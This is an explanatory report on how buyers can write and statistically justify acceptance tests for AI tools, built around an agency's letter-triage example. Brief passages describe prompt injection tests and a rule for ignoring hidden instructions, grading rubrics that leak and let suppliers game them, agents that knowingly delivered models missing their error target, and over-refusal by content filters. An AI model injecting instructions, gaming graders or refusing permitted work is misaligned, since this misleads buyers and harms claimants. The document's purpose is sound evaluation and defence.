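A tool can meet an average target and still work badly for one group. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 urgent letters come from people writing in a second language. If the tool catches 99% of the other 4,500 but only 89% of these, it catches 4,900 in all and meets the 2% limit exactly, but it misses 11% of that group's urgent letters, nearly three times the clerks' overall rate. Setting a minimum catch rate for each group prevents this. Some buyers may prefer to limit the gap between groups, but a supplier could narrow the gap by making the tool worse for everyone else. The agency should name the groups in advance and keep the list short, because each one needs enough test letters of its own.

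A robust system gives nearly the same result when its input changes in ways that should not matter. A tester can blur a scan, misspell some words or rephrase a sentence, then count how many verdicts change. This count is only useful alongside the miss rate, because a tool that never flags anything is perfectly stable. To test security, the tester adds hostile instructions to letters, as in the prompt injection attacks described earlier. A hard gate suits attacks that are already public, since the supplier has had a chance to block them. No pass mark can cover the new attacks that will appear after acceptance.

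Response time needs a limit on slow cases as well as on the average. Liang uses the 95th percentile, the time within which the system finishes 95% of requests. An hour is fast enough for post that used to wait until the next morning, but someone typing a question into a chat window will give up within a minute. FINOS's acceptance criteria also include usability and behaviour under stress or with invalid inputs. The agency could feed the tool a blank page, a photograph and a 90-page medical file to see whether it reports an error or marks them as routine.

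Even a tool that passes all these tests can leave the agency worse off. Suppose it flags 98% of urgent letters, but the clerks, used to false alarms, wrongly dismiss 3% of the urgent letters it flags. Then only about 95% of urgent letters (0.98 × 0.97) get urgent treatment. The agency misses about 250 a year, up from 200 before it had the tool. It therefore needs a criterion for the tool and its users together. Withholding payment because the agency's own clerks were careless would be unfair, so the joint result fits better as a condition for authorising use, with the tool's own miss rate as the criterion for acceptance.

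### Grading free text

Suppose the agency also wants an assistant that drafts replies to claimants' questions. Two drafts can both be right without sharing a sentence, so someone has to judge what they mean. Software can do part of this checking. For an assistant that looks up documents, FINOS suggests loading a test document store with known facts and checking the answers against them. If the store gives an appeal deadline of 30 days, a draft that gives 60 is wrong.

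For the rest, graders need a rubric, a list of written questions with rules for answering them. The agency's rubric might ask whether the draft answers the claimant's question, omits anything the claimant must do, promises a decision nobody has made, or reveals someone else's details. Yes-or-no questions like these are easier to grade consistently than a mark out of ten for "quality", but even they can be worded too vaguely to grade. GSA's final clause lets the government assess a model for "unsolicited ideological content", and Will quotes a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, saying the phrase could mean very different things to different people. An agency that wanted to test for this would have to define it, for example as a political opinion in reply to a purely factual question.

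Human graders disagree even with a good rubric. Liang recommends worked examples, a procedure for settling disagreements, and regular samples that two people grade independently. These samples also show how much the buyer can expect of any grader. If two benefits experts agree on 85% of drafts, a contract that requires 95% of drafts to be "correct" will lead to disputes about the graders.

A language model can grade thousands of drafts cheaply. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges on which of two answers was better 85% of the time, excluding ties, while the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. But GPT-4 tended to favour longer answers and answers shown in a certain position. Current models are much better, but they may still share the blind spots of the system they are grading, particularly if it uses the same model. Liang would use models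 only for low-risk grading, check their marks against people's, and keep the grading instructions from leaking. A supplier that had those instructions could tune its drafts to get higher marks.

The usual way to report agreement between graders is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where p₀ is the share of cases on which the graders agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Frochte and Schmidt (2026), in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, had two language models classify 40 reports. They agreed on 35, so p₀ was 87.5%, and kappa was 0.79, which implies a chance agreement of about 40%. The researchers settled the other five themselves. Two models can agree and both be wrong, however, so a buyer should compare a model's marks with those of its own experts.

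Comparing the grader with the experts requires plenty of bad drafts. If only 5% of drafts are bad, a grader that passes everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time. The agency should add flawed drafts and measure what share of them the grader catches. If the grader catches half of the bad drafts and never fails a good one, an assistant with 4% bad drafts will appear to have 2%.

A grader may also rank deliveries well but have the pass mark in the wrong place. In one part of their study, Frochte and Schmidt compared an automatic check of nine features of an engineering model with ratings by the person who had built the real device. The two rankings matched closely, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Yet the check passed five of the seven models that the builder rated "not good" overall. A buyer should therefore test whether the grader and a human rater agree near the pass mark, where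 disagreement affects the decision.

### A protocol built on acceptance tests

Liang's protocol organises these choices into a routine for developing a system around a language model. It extends other researchers' earlier adaptations of test-driven development, in which programmers write a test before the code that has to pass it. The development team first writes tests that the current system fails. It then improves the system by any means, such as new prompts, better document search, further training or tighter limits on the tools the model can use. The team releases the system only when it passes every gate with enough statistical confidence.

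The tests come from "acceptance contracts". These are structured statements, not legal agreements, of what the system must do, what it must not do, how the team will measure this, and who is accountable for the remaining risk. Liang's main example is an assistant that answers employees' questions about company policy. It has five contracts:

- Functional: it answers from the policy documents and asks for missing details.
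- Factual: an approved source supports every statement about eligibility, with a citation.
- Safety: it refuses to reveal a colleague's protected information and ignores instructions hidden in documents.
- Business: it passes fewer simple questions to the help desk, while complaints and reopened cases stay below the existing level.
- Operational: its response time and cost stay within budget.

If a new version handles more questions without human help but makes more unsupported citations, the team cannot release it. When the live system fails in a new way, the team adds that case to its permanent tests. If a waiver lets a system through despite a failed gate, the release record must include the waiver and the name of the person who approved it. The team must also justify any change to a threshold, since Liang thinks this can matter as much as changing the model.

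The protocol is sensible, but Liang has not yet run the proposed experiment comparing it with two common habits: adjusting prompts until the results look good, and testing only after the system is built. Some of the gates also need more work. One typical gate requires "no statistically significant regression" for protected groups of cases, which is easy to pass with a small test. If the old version caught 96 of 100 urgent letters and the new one catches 90 of another 100, the drop is not significant at the usual 5% level. The agency would do better to require evidence that recall has fallen by no more than, say, one percentage point.

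A buyer also has to adapt the protocol, because Liang wrote it for a team that controls both the tests and the system. The supplier can have the contracts and some practice tests, but not the sealed test set. The business contract cannot be an acceptance criterion without a live trial, because complaints can't be counted until the system has users. It works better as a condition for a final staged payment.

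### Is a refusal a failure?

Language models sometimes refuse requests, and a refusal can be correct or a fault. The agency's assistant should refuse to tell someone what benefits their neighbour receives, but it should not refuse to explain how to appeal. A test therefore needs both requests the system must refuse and requests it must fulfil. Otherwise, a system that refuses everything or nothing could get full marks.

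In its March draft, GSA proposed a general rule on refusals. The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the contractor's or service provider's "discretionary policies", and the government could use it for "any lawful Government purpose". Nextgov's *Trade and industry groups warn of risks* (2026) notes that the second phrase followed a dispute between the government and the AI company Anthropic. *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, a note by the law firm Burr & Forman, describes the ban on refusals as a clear response to the Pentagon's part in that dispute. The firm thinks GSA wanted to stop suppliers' safety rules from overriding lawful federal uses.

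A reasonable argument for the rule is that a public body answers to courts and voters for how it uses a tool, and it cannot plan its work around a supplier's policy that may change next month. But the Coalition for Government Procurement, a contractors' association, pointed out in its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that all modern models have built-in safeguards. If those counted as discretionary policies, it wrote, the government might be unable to buy any safe commercial model. It asked for an exception for legal, security and essential safety refusals. EFF's *Tech Nonprofits to Feds* (2026) went further, calling it misguided to limit safeguards that a company considers necessary and urging GSA to start over.

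GSA removed both provisions in June. According to Jenner & Block, the June draft limited the government's licence to the purposes in the contract and to commercially available features. The firm also advised suppliers to keep a record of relevant queries their models decline. Buyers would benefit from a similar record during a test.

The March draft rule would have made a poor acceptance criterion. A tester can see that a system refused a task but usually can't tell whether the reason was a legal duty, a safety measure or a commercial policy. The draft also did not require contractors to retrain a model or alter its weights, so it could have banned a refusal by an added filter while allowing the same refusal by the model itself. A buyer can avoid these problems by listing, before awarding the contract, the tasks the system must perform and those it must refuse. A system that refuses a required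 task then fails regardless of the reason, and a supplier that objects to a task can say so before signing.

Refusals need their own count because they can be rare overall but concentrated in the most serious cases. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark of military questions, found that even the model that refused most often declined only 1.7% of them. But refusals tended to concentrate in questions with serious consequences, such as when troops may engage a target or how they must treat detainees. The letter tool could have a similar problem if a content filter blocks text about self-harm. If it refused 60 letters a year out of 100,000, the average would hardly change, but those 60 might include most of the letters that mention suicide. The agency should count any letter the tool declines to process as missed, unless the tool sends it straight to a clerk.

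### What a pass on behaviour leaves open

All the criteria so far judge a system by its outputs. Frochte and Schmidt's study, from October 2026, shows that outputs can be right while the mechanism behind them is wrong. They had AI agents built on 16 language models act as engineering suppliers. Each agent received a description of a device and measurements of its behaviour, and had to deliver a simulation in Modelica, a language in which engineers assemble models from standard parts such as springs and coils. Four of the devices were simulated and one was a real switching magnet.

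For the simulated devices, the researchers derived the pass mark from the noise in the measurements. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a delivered model has an additional systematic error b, the expected squared deviation from the measurements is σ² + b². They decided to tolerate a systematic error as large as the noise, so the root-mean-square deviation could be at most √2 σ, or about 1.4 times the noise. Moving the mark anywhere between 1.3 and 1.6 changed the number of passes only from 84 to 87, so the exact choice made little difference. A buyer can run the same check on any threshold that seems arbitrary.

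The agents knew the noise level but not the pass mark. Of the 48 deliveries that used permitted parts but failed on behaviour, 40 contained fits with error above the pass mark even on the data used for fitting. In 23 of these, the agent reported excess error or a limitation of the model but delivered anyway. The researchers then repeated three combinations of agent and task that had mostly failed. None of the nine new attempts without a stated pass mark passed, compared with 13 of the 24 that were given one. The result may not apply to agents that were already succeeding, but it supports telling suppliers the pass mark even when the test cases stay secret.

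One delivered model of a battery-powered motor passed easily although its physics was impossible. It deviated from the measurements by only 1.03 times the noise and passed five further experiments that no agent had seen. But over 20 seconds, the simulated motor drew 32.9 kJ of electrical energy and delivered 62.1 kJ of mechanical energy. In a motor of this kind, a single constant determines both the voltage it generates as it turns and the torque it gets from a current, but the agent had fitted a separate constant for each. The battery voltage, resistance and other electrical values could therefore all be too low by the same factor without changing the current or speed. More measurements of current and speed could not have exposed the mistake, but comparing the power going in with the power coming out did.

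This was the only one of 68 models with such a motor to fail the energy check, so the study shows that the problem can occur but not that it is common. Three other models delivered for the same device passed even though their friction was constant, while the true friction rose with speed. After starting up, the motor ran at nearly the same speed throughout each experiment, so both kinds of friction fitted within the agreed tolerance. Only a test with a load heavy enough to nearly stop the motor would have distinguished them.

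A model with the wrong mechanism may do no harm until something changes. The researchers altered the three simpler devices, for instance by making a part 50% heavier, and made the same change in the models that had passed. All 39 models of two of the devices still met the standard, but only 6 of the 19 models of the third did. The third device was a sled whose friction the measurements had not determined.

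The letter tool could also pass for the wrong reason, much as the pneumonia model's rule about asthma would have looked correct on old records. Suppose clerks used to stamp urgent letters before scanning them, and the tool learned to look for the stamp. It would do very well on old letters, including those in a sealed test set, but miss most of the urgent letters in new, unstamped post. The agency can check for this by editing letters and rerunning them, as in the tests of stated reasons. Erasing a stamp should not change the tool's classification, and adding "the bailiffs come on Friday" to a routine letter should make the tool flag it. A few hundred reruns would be enough to expose a tool that relied on the stamp, provided someone had thought of the stamp beforehand.

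## How many test cases justify a pass?

The agency's 2% limit applies to every urgent letter the tool will read, but a test covers only a sample of them. A tool with a true miss rate of 3% can get through a small test without missing any, and an excellent tool can fail through bad luck. Both mistakes become less likely as the test grows. But people have to label every letter in the test, so the agency must decide how much certainty to pay for.

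### The binomial plan

Buyers of factory goods have long faced the same problem, and they usually solve it with acceptance sampling. They inspect a random sample and accept the delivery if they find few enough defects. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to the US military's checks on equipment at delivery. *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?*, a page from the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a plan by the sample size, n, and the most defects a passing sample may contain, c. For the agency buying the system, a defect is a missed urgent letter. Only urgent letters count towards n, because a routine letter cannot produce this defect.

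If the tool's true miss rate is p and each miss is independent of the others, its probability of passing is

Pass(p) = Σ (k = 0 to c) [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where each term is the probability of exactly k misses. To use the formula, the buyer needs two values of p: one that it wants to reject, here 2%, and one that it would gladly accept, say 0.5%. Then

buyer's risk = Pass(2%), the probability that a tool which is too poor passes;

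supplier's risk = 1 − Pass(0.5%), the probability that a tool which is good enough fails.

Testing "at 95% confidence" means keeping the buyer's risk to 5% or less. If the plan allows no misses, the buyer's risk for n letters is 0.98ⁿ. This is 5.03% for 148 letters and 4.93% for 149, so the agency needs 149 urgent letters with none missed. To allow up to two misses, it needs 313 letters. A tool that misses 2% then has a 0.18% chance of no misses, 1.15% of one and 3.65% of two, which add up to 4.97% before rounding.

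The two plans protect the agency equally well but affect the supplier very differently. The table gives the probability of passing under each plan and under a larger one.

| True miss rate | 149 letters, no misses | 313 letters, up to 2 misses | 456 letters, up to 4 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 86% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 47% | 79% | 92% |
| 1% | 22% | 39% | 52% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
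| 3% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Engineers plot these figures as an operating characteristic curve, with the true error rate along the bottom and the probability of passing up the side. All three curves start at 100% for a tool that never misses and reach about 5% at the limit. The curve for the 149-letter plan falls steeply from the start. The other two stay high at low error rates and then drop, so a good tool is more likely to pass. At a true miss rate of 0.5%, the supplier's risk is 53% under the smallest plan, 21% under the middle one and 8% under the largest.

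Klie and colleagues describe how to find the smallest suitable plan. The search starts with no misses allowed and finds the smallest sample that keeps the buyer's risk low enough. If the supplier's risk is still too high, the search repeats with one more miss allowed. For a buyer's risk of 5% and a supplier's risk of 10%, it stops at a sample of 456 letters with up to four misses allowed.

Even under that plan, a tool that misses 1% of urgent letters, well within the 2% limit, fails the test nearly half the time. Suppliers therefore need to aim far below 2% and should see the plan before they bid.

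Many contracts set only one performance figure. Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, criticised this practice in US defence testing. A tool that exactly meets the figure counts as both just bad enough to reject and just good enough to accept, so the buyer's risk of accepting it and the supplier's risk of having it rejected add up to 100%. If the buyer limits its risk to 5%, the supplier's risk is 95%. In one of Truett's examples, the requirement is a 90% success rate and the test allows two failures in 50 trials. A system that succeeds 95% of the time would pass this test only 54% of the time.

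European law on measuring instruments avoids this by setting limits for both good and bad batches. Even so, a strict plan can be hard on suppliers. *Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (2019) calculates that a standard plan, which tests 50 instruments and allows no faults, rejects good batches 39.5% of the time.

### The labelling bill

About 5% of the agency's letters are urgent, so finding 313 urgent ones means labelling about 6,260 letters. At a minute each, that takes over 100 hours, not counting time to check the labels. The 149-letter plan means labelling about 2,980 letters, and the 456-letter plan about 9,120. These are averages, and a random sample of 6,260 will contain fewer than 313 urgent letters about half the time. Labelling about 6,850 letters would give a 95% chance of finding at least 313.

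The same sample also contains nearly 6,000 routine letters, enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 10% to within about 0.8 percentage points. Testing limits for particular groups requires a larger random sample. To show that the tool misses at most 4% of urgent letters from people writing in a second language, the agency needs at least 74 such letters with none missed. If they make up a tenth of urgent letters, the sample of 6,260 contains about 31. The agency could label 14,800 letters at random to get about 74, but collecting extra letters from that group would require much less labelling.

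Buyers often report a result as a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true rate in, say, 95% of repeated tests. Anglin (2026) shows why the method of calculation matters in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*. In one example, a model finds 264 of the 300 relevant texts in a set of 2,000, a recall of 88%. The sample size for recall is 300, not 2,000. The textbook (Wald) interval is then 84.3% to 91.7%, close to the 83.8% to 91.2% from the more reliable Wilson method. With only 30 relevant texts, the Wald interval is 76.3% to 99.6% and the Wilson interval is 71.9% to 95.5%.

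The textbook method is least accurate near 0% and 100%, where a good tool's results lie. Suppose the agency tested 313 letters and passed any tool whose one-sided 95% upper limit was below 2%. With the textbook formula, a tool with three misses would pass, and the buyer's risk would be about 13% instead of 5%. The large-sample formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* similarly gives a margin of error of zero when a test finds no failures, however few cases the tester ran. An exact binomial calculation avoids the problem.

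### Retests and long lists of criteria

Allowing three attempts, each on fresh letters, raises the buyer's risk from 5% to about 14% (1 − 0.95³). The agency can allow three attempts and still keep its total risk to 5% if it makes each one harder. With no misses allowed, each attempt would need 202 urgent letters instead of 149, so the agency would have to label more letters. A tool with a miss rate of 0.5% would pass within three of these harder attempts about 74% of the time, compared with 47% for a single attempt on 149 letters.

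Long lists of criteria raise the supplier's risk instead. A system with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent criteria has only a 35% chance of passing them all (0.9¹⁰). To have a 90% chance overall, it needs about a 99% chance on each. Reaching 99% on the miss-rate criterion would take about 780 urgent letters, with up to nine misses allowed. Real criteria usually overlap, since a tool that does well on clean scans will probably do well on blurred ones, so the chance of passing all ten is often better than 35%.

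The buyer's risk of accepting an inadequate tool needs no correction for the number of criteria. A tool that falls short on one criterion must still pass the test for it, and its chance of doing so is at most 5%, however well it does on the other nine.

### Letters that resemble each other

The binomial formula treats every letter as new information. But letters from one office may share a form, a scanner and a local way of describing problems, so a tool that misses one may well miss others. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

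design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

effective number of cases = n / design effect.

Here m is the number of letters from each office, and ρ measures how similar the tool's results are within an office. It is 0 if results from the same office are no more alike than results from different offices, and 1 if the tool always gets either all or none of an office's letters right.

Suppose the agency has several hundred offices and takes 16 urgent letters from each of 20. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 2.5 and the 320 letters are equivalent to about 128 independent ones. Even a perfect score would not justify a pass. Taking four letters from each of 80 offices would require the same amount of labelling but would be equivalent to about 246 independent letters.

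Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much less precise a language model's test score becomes when many problems come from the same source. One test set contained school mathematics problems, with many variants of each template. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between samples. When they came from only ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The effect was smaller for software repair, where 40 tasks from two code repositories gave about as precise a score as 26 tasks chosen at random.

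A test drawn from a few offices gives little evidence of how much offices differ, so the agency has to estimate ρ from other data. For the repair tasks, Qiu used results from ten earlier systems and predicted the typical effect to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. The calculation also has to account for how many sources exist. If the agency has only 20 offices and samples them all in proportion to their post, differences between offices don't add to the uncertainty.

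The same problem arises when one person writes several of the letters. Anglin found that an accurate interval for texts grouped by author needs both the effective number of cases and a correction for the small number of authors.

Running the same letter many times is an extreme case of repetition. Ten runs of 149 letters produce 1,490 verdicts but cover only 149 letters. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated each item ten times. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt, each item's ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

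Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how consistent the tool's verdicts are. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend fitting an explicit statistical model to test results, which can separate sources of variation and estimate how hard each item is. If the tool will read each letter once in service, the agency can count only the first run of each letter towards the pass decision.

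### When the labels are wrong

Klie and colleagues report errors in 6.42% of sentences in a name-recognition dataset and 2.01% of items in a set of film reviews, both widely used by researchers. Error rates like these in test data can obscure whether a system meets a 2% limit.

Even a low rate of labelling errors can make a perfect tool fail. Suppose the agency's labellers wrongly mark one in every 1,000 routine letters as urgent. The sample of 6,260 has about 5,950 routine letters, so about six of them would be added to the 313 urgent ones. A perfect tool would not flag these six, and the test would count them as misses. Because the test allows only two misses, the perfect tool would fail about 94% of the time.

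The opposite error favours the supplier. If the labellers overlook an urgent letter, it isn't counted as urgent, so the test doesn't record a miss if the tool overlooks it too. The letters that people overlook are probably the subtle ones, which the tool is also more likely to miss.

Specialists should therefore recheck every apparent miss without knowing the tool's verdict, and the agency should mix in other letters so that they cannot guess it. They should also recheck a random sample of letters labelled routine, because corrections to apparent misses can only help the supplier.

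When a language model does the grading, the buyer can adjust the pass mark for its errors. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) sets out such a method. Suppose a grader detects 90% of real failures and wrongly reports 1% of good outputs as failures. A system with a true failure rate of 2% then appears to fail at a rate of

0.9 × 2% + 0.01 × 98% = 2.78%.

The tester starts from 2.78% instead of 2% and lowers the pass mark to allow for sampling error. The grader's error rates come from a small set of outputs with trusted labels, so the tester also allows for uncertainty in those rates, which can be large. If the 1% figure comes from 300 good outputs, it is uncertain by about one percentage point either way, which is half the agency's limit. The method is therefore much more practical for a limit of 20% than for one of 2%.

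### Harms too rare to measure

A perfect score doesn't prove that the error rate is zero, as Liang notes about critical safety failures. If a test of n independent cases finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, says it takes 299 cases to rule out a rate of 1%. Ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. Meeting the agency's criterion of no successful planted-instruction attacks in 300 attempts therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that attacks like those tested succeed less than 1% of the time.

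The agency would need about 30,000 urgent letters, six years' worth, to show that the tool misses fewer than one in 10,000. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure.

Kaur argues against dismissing clean results altogether, because their value depends on how common the harm is. Suppose a tester wants to know if a model fails 1% or 0.5% of the time, and 520 prompts produce no failures. This result is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, so it is strong evidence for that rate. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is only about 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate.

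Tests that probe harder can help with rare harms. In an illustration by Kaur, a skilled attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, it provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts would for a harm with a rate of 0.1%. A campaign that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe systems provides no evidence either way. The two percentages are hard to know, because a buyer rarely has a collection of known safe and unsafe systems to test the campaign on.

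A buyer can also reduce the testing it needs through engineering. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* considers programs proven not to fail on most inputs. If the proof covers all but one in a million cases, showing a failure rate of one in a billion takes about 3,000 tests on the remaining cases. Nobody can prove that a language model will recognise urgency, but the agency can add ordinary code that sends every letter containing words such as "suicide" to a clerk, however the model classifies it, and then check that code.

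### Stopping early

A fixed sample size wastes effort when the result is clear early. If a tool misses five of the first 20 urgent letters, nobody needs to label thousands more. In a sequential test, the tester examines one letter at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough. According to the international standards body ISO (2006), sequential plans have the smallest average sample size of all plans with similar statistical properties.

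Abraham Wald developed the standard method in the 1940s. After each case, the tester divides the probability of the results so far if the true miss rate is 2% by their probability if it is 0.5%. Each hit multiplies this ratio by 0.98/0.995, or about 0.985, and each miss multiplies it by 4. For a buyer's risk of 5% and a supplier's risk of 10%, the tester accepts the tool when the ratio falls to 0.05/0.90 and rejects it when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.10.

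The tool passes after 191 urgent letters without a miss, or after 283 with one. It fails if the second miss comes within the first 36 letters or the third within the first 128. On average, the test takes roughly 300 urgent letters for a tool that misses 0.5% and fewer than 200 for one that misses 2%. The fixed plan with similar risks always takes 456.

Sequential inspection no longer reduces the number of items to check when the tool's error rate lies between the acceptable and unacceptable rates, because neither rate fits the results well. In simulations by Klie and colleagues on their two datasets, sequential inspection of the names dataset, whose error rate was far above the limit, took 92 items on average, against 585 for a fixed plan. On the film reviews, with an acceptable error rate of 2% and an unacceptable one of 5%, it took 620 items on average, about twice the fixed plan's 305.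 They recommend stopping when the number of items inspected reaches the fixed plan's sample size, then applying that plan's pass mark. With an adjusted version of this cap, the average for the film reviews fell to 155.

The tester must fix the stopping rule before starting. Suppose the agency accepts the tool if it finds no misses in the first 149 letters, and otherwise continues to a total of 313 and allows up to two misses. Each rule carries a 5% buyer's risk when used alone, but a tool that misses 2% has about an 8% chance of passing when both are used. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses "anytime-valid" bounds, which remain correct however often the tester looks at the results but require somewhat more cases than a fixed-size test.

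BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, a British edition of an international standard, assumes that faults occur randomly and independently. The agency therefore has to shuffle the letters, or a good tool could fail because the test began with a bad batch from one office. Suppliers may also object that one disputed label can end the test. Neither side knows in advance how long the labellers will be needed, so a fixed price or deadline is harder to agree. For a test of a few hundred letters, many buyers will reasonably prefer the fixed plan.

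### Counting earlier evidence

If another agency has already tested the same tool, the buyer can use Bayesian statistics to take those results into account. The buyer describes its beliefs about the miss rate before its own test as a probability distribution, called a prior, and then updates the prior with the results of that test.

A convenient prior is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which works roughly like the results of an earlier test. After x misses in n letters, it becomes Beta(a + x, b + n − x). If the agency starts with no view, it can use Beta(1, 1), which treats all miss rates as equally likely. It then needs 148 letters without a miss to be 95% sure that the true rate is below 2%, almost the same as before. If the other agency found no misses in 200 urgent letters, counting them at full weight would make the benefits agency 98% sure before it had tested anything. Since the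 other agency's post is different, the benefits agency might count the 200 letters as only 50. It would then need 98 of its own, still without a miss.

Bayesian plans also use a different measure of risk. The ordinary buyer's risk is the probability that a bad tool passes. *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (2019) uses the probability that a tool which has passed is bad, which is closer to what a buyer wants to know. This probability depends on how many of the tools on the market are bad. Suppose good tools miss 0.5%, bad tools miss 2%, and the agency uses the 313-letter plan. If 30% of the tools are bad, only about 3% of those that pass are bad. If 90% are bad, the figure rises to 36% with the same test.

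Small tests look particularly weak under the Bayesian calculation. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (2024) applied it to batches of 1,200 items that only just pass a standard ISO inspection. For some of the small-sample plans, the probability that such a batch breaks the quality limit was close to 1.

The main objection is that somebody has to choose the prior. *Conformity assessment* found that a more optimistic prior lowered the buyer's calculated risk and slightly raised the supplier's, with no change in the test. A supplier will naturally propose a prior based on its own best results. It may have tested an earlier version of the model, or chosen which customers' results to share. An acceptance test is supposed to check the supplier's claims, so using those claims to justify a smaller test is partly circular.

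Earlier evidence deserves weight if an independent tester evaluated the same version on similar cases and reported every result. The contract should fix the prior before testing starts. It should also require a minimum number of new cases, so that a tool cannot pass on its reputation alone.

### How testing changes what the seller delivers

The calculations so far assume the tool's quality is fixed, but a supplier can choose what to deliver based on how the buyer will test it. *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as a game between a seller and a buyer.

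The seller has several versions of a model, and better ones cost more to supply. It publishes a price and a claimed quality for each, and the buyer orders one. The seller then decides which version to deliver. At the same time, the buyer decides whether to pay for a test on T cases, and sets a threshold θ, the smallest number of correct answers it will accept. A version that answers a share α of cases correctly passes with probability

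δ = Σ (i = θ to T) [T! / (i! (T − i)!)] × αⁱ × (1 − α)ᵀ⁻ⁱ.

This is the earlier binomial sum, with correct answers in place of misses. The 313-letter plan has T = 313 and θ = 311.

When the buyer tests, the seller's expected profit is δ × (price − cost of the version delivered), where δ is the chance of passing. The cheap version has a bigger margin but a smaller chance of passing. With a very low threshold, both versions nearly always pass, so delivering the cheap one is more profitable. Raising the threshold hurts the cheap version more than the good one, until delivering the good one becomes more profitable. If the threshold is too high, the good version often fails as well and the test is no longer worth its cost. Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about how cost rises with quality, the seller delivers either the version ordered or the cheapest one.

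If the test costs more than it could save, the buyer does not test and the seller always delivers the cheapest version. The seller also does this if the test is affordable but too inaccurate to make honesty profitable. If the test is both affordable and accurate enough, then in equilibrium the buyer tests some of the time and the seller cheats some of the time. This is because the seller would have reason to cheat if the buyer never tested, but testing would waste money if the seller never cheated.

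Suppose a tool that misses 0.5% is worth $300,000 to the agency and one that misses 2% is worth $50,000. The agency orders the good tool for $200,000. The good tool costs the seller $120,000 to supply, and the poor one costs $40,000. Testing 313 urgent letters costs $10,000. If the agency uses the 313-letter plan's threshold, the formulas of Li and colleagues imply that the agency tests 59% of the time and the seller delivers the poor tool 19% of the time.

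At the same cost per letter, the 149-letter plan raises the rate of cheating to 29%, and the 456-letter plan lowers it to 15%. All three plans catch the poor tool equally often, but the smallest plan also rejects the good tool more than half the time. This makes testing less attractive to the buyer and cheating safer for the seller. Keeping the supplier's risk low therefore benefits the buyer too.

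Sometimes even a nearly free test does not deter the seller from delivering a poor model. In an example that Li and colleagues call a trading trap, a poor model is worth 11 to the buyer and costs 9, while a good one is worth 1,000 and costs 10. A buyer that orders the good model but receives the poor one still gains 1 by keeping it. The buyer therefore has no reason to test, and the seller knows this, so the buyer does best to order the poor model for 9.

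This trap exists because the buyer in the game cannot commit to testing. A public agency can commit by writing a compulsory acceptance test into the contract. Cheating then no longer pays in the letter example, because a seller that is certain to be tested expects to earn about $63,000 if it is honest and about $8,000 if it cheats.

Unlike the seller in the game, many real suppliers do not know exactly how good their tool will be on the buyer's letters, and most care about their reputation. The game also assumes that a rejected delivery costs the seller nothing. Charging the supplier for each failed test would make it riskier to submit a weak tool, but it would also penalize suppliers whose good tools fail by chance, so it is fair only if the test is large enough to make such failures rare.

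## How is a system tested in the conditions of its use?

A test on 313 urgent letters can show how often a tool misses similar letters when run the way the testers ran it. The benefits agency needs to know how well the tool will work on next month's post, scanned on the agency's own machines, with clerks dealing with the flags between phone calls. Operational test and evaluation, the independent testing with typical users described earlier, is meant to show this. The US military has the most developed procedure for it, and some of the best public evidence of what happens without it comes from hospitals.

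### Why good scores fail to carry over

Test cases often differ from live ones. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two systems but 0.82 on X-rays from a third. Pneumonia was far more common in one of the two original systems, and a network could identify the source of an X-ray more than 99.9% of the time, so the model could score well partly by recognising the hospital.

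Test items can also leak. A developer may train on web text that contains the test, or a supplier may tune its tool on cases it saw in an earlier round. The model can then repeat a memorised answer instead of working it out. Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote about 1,000 new school maths problems to match a well-known public set. Some families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time hardly dropped. The agency can copy this check by comparing the tool's recall on its sealed test set with its recall on letters that arrived last week, which no supplier can have seen. A large gap means either that the test set has leaked or that the incoming letters have changed.

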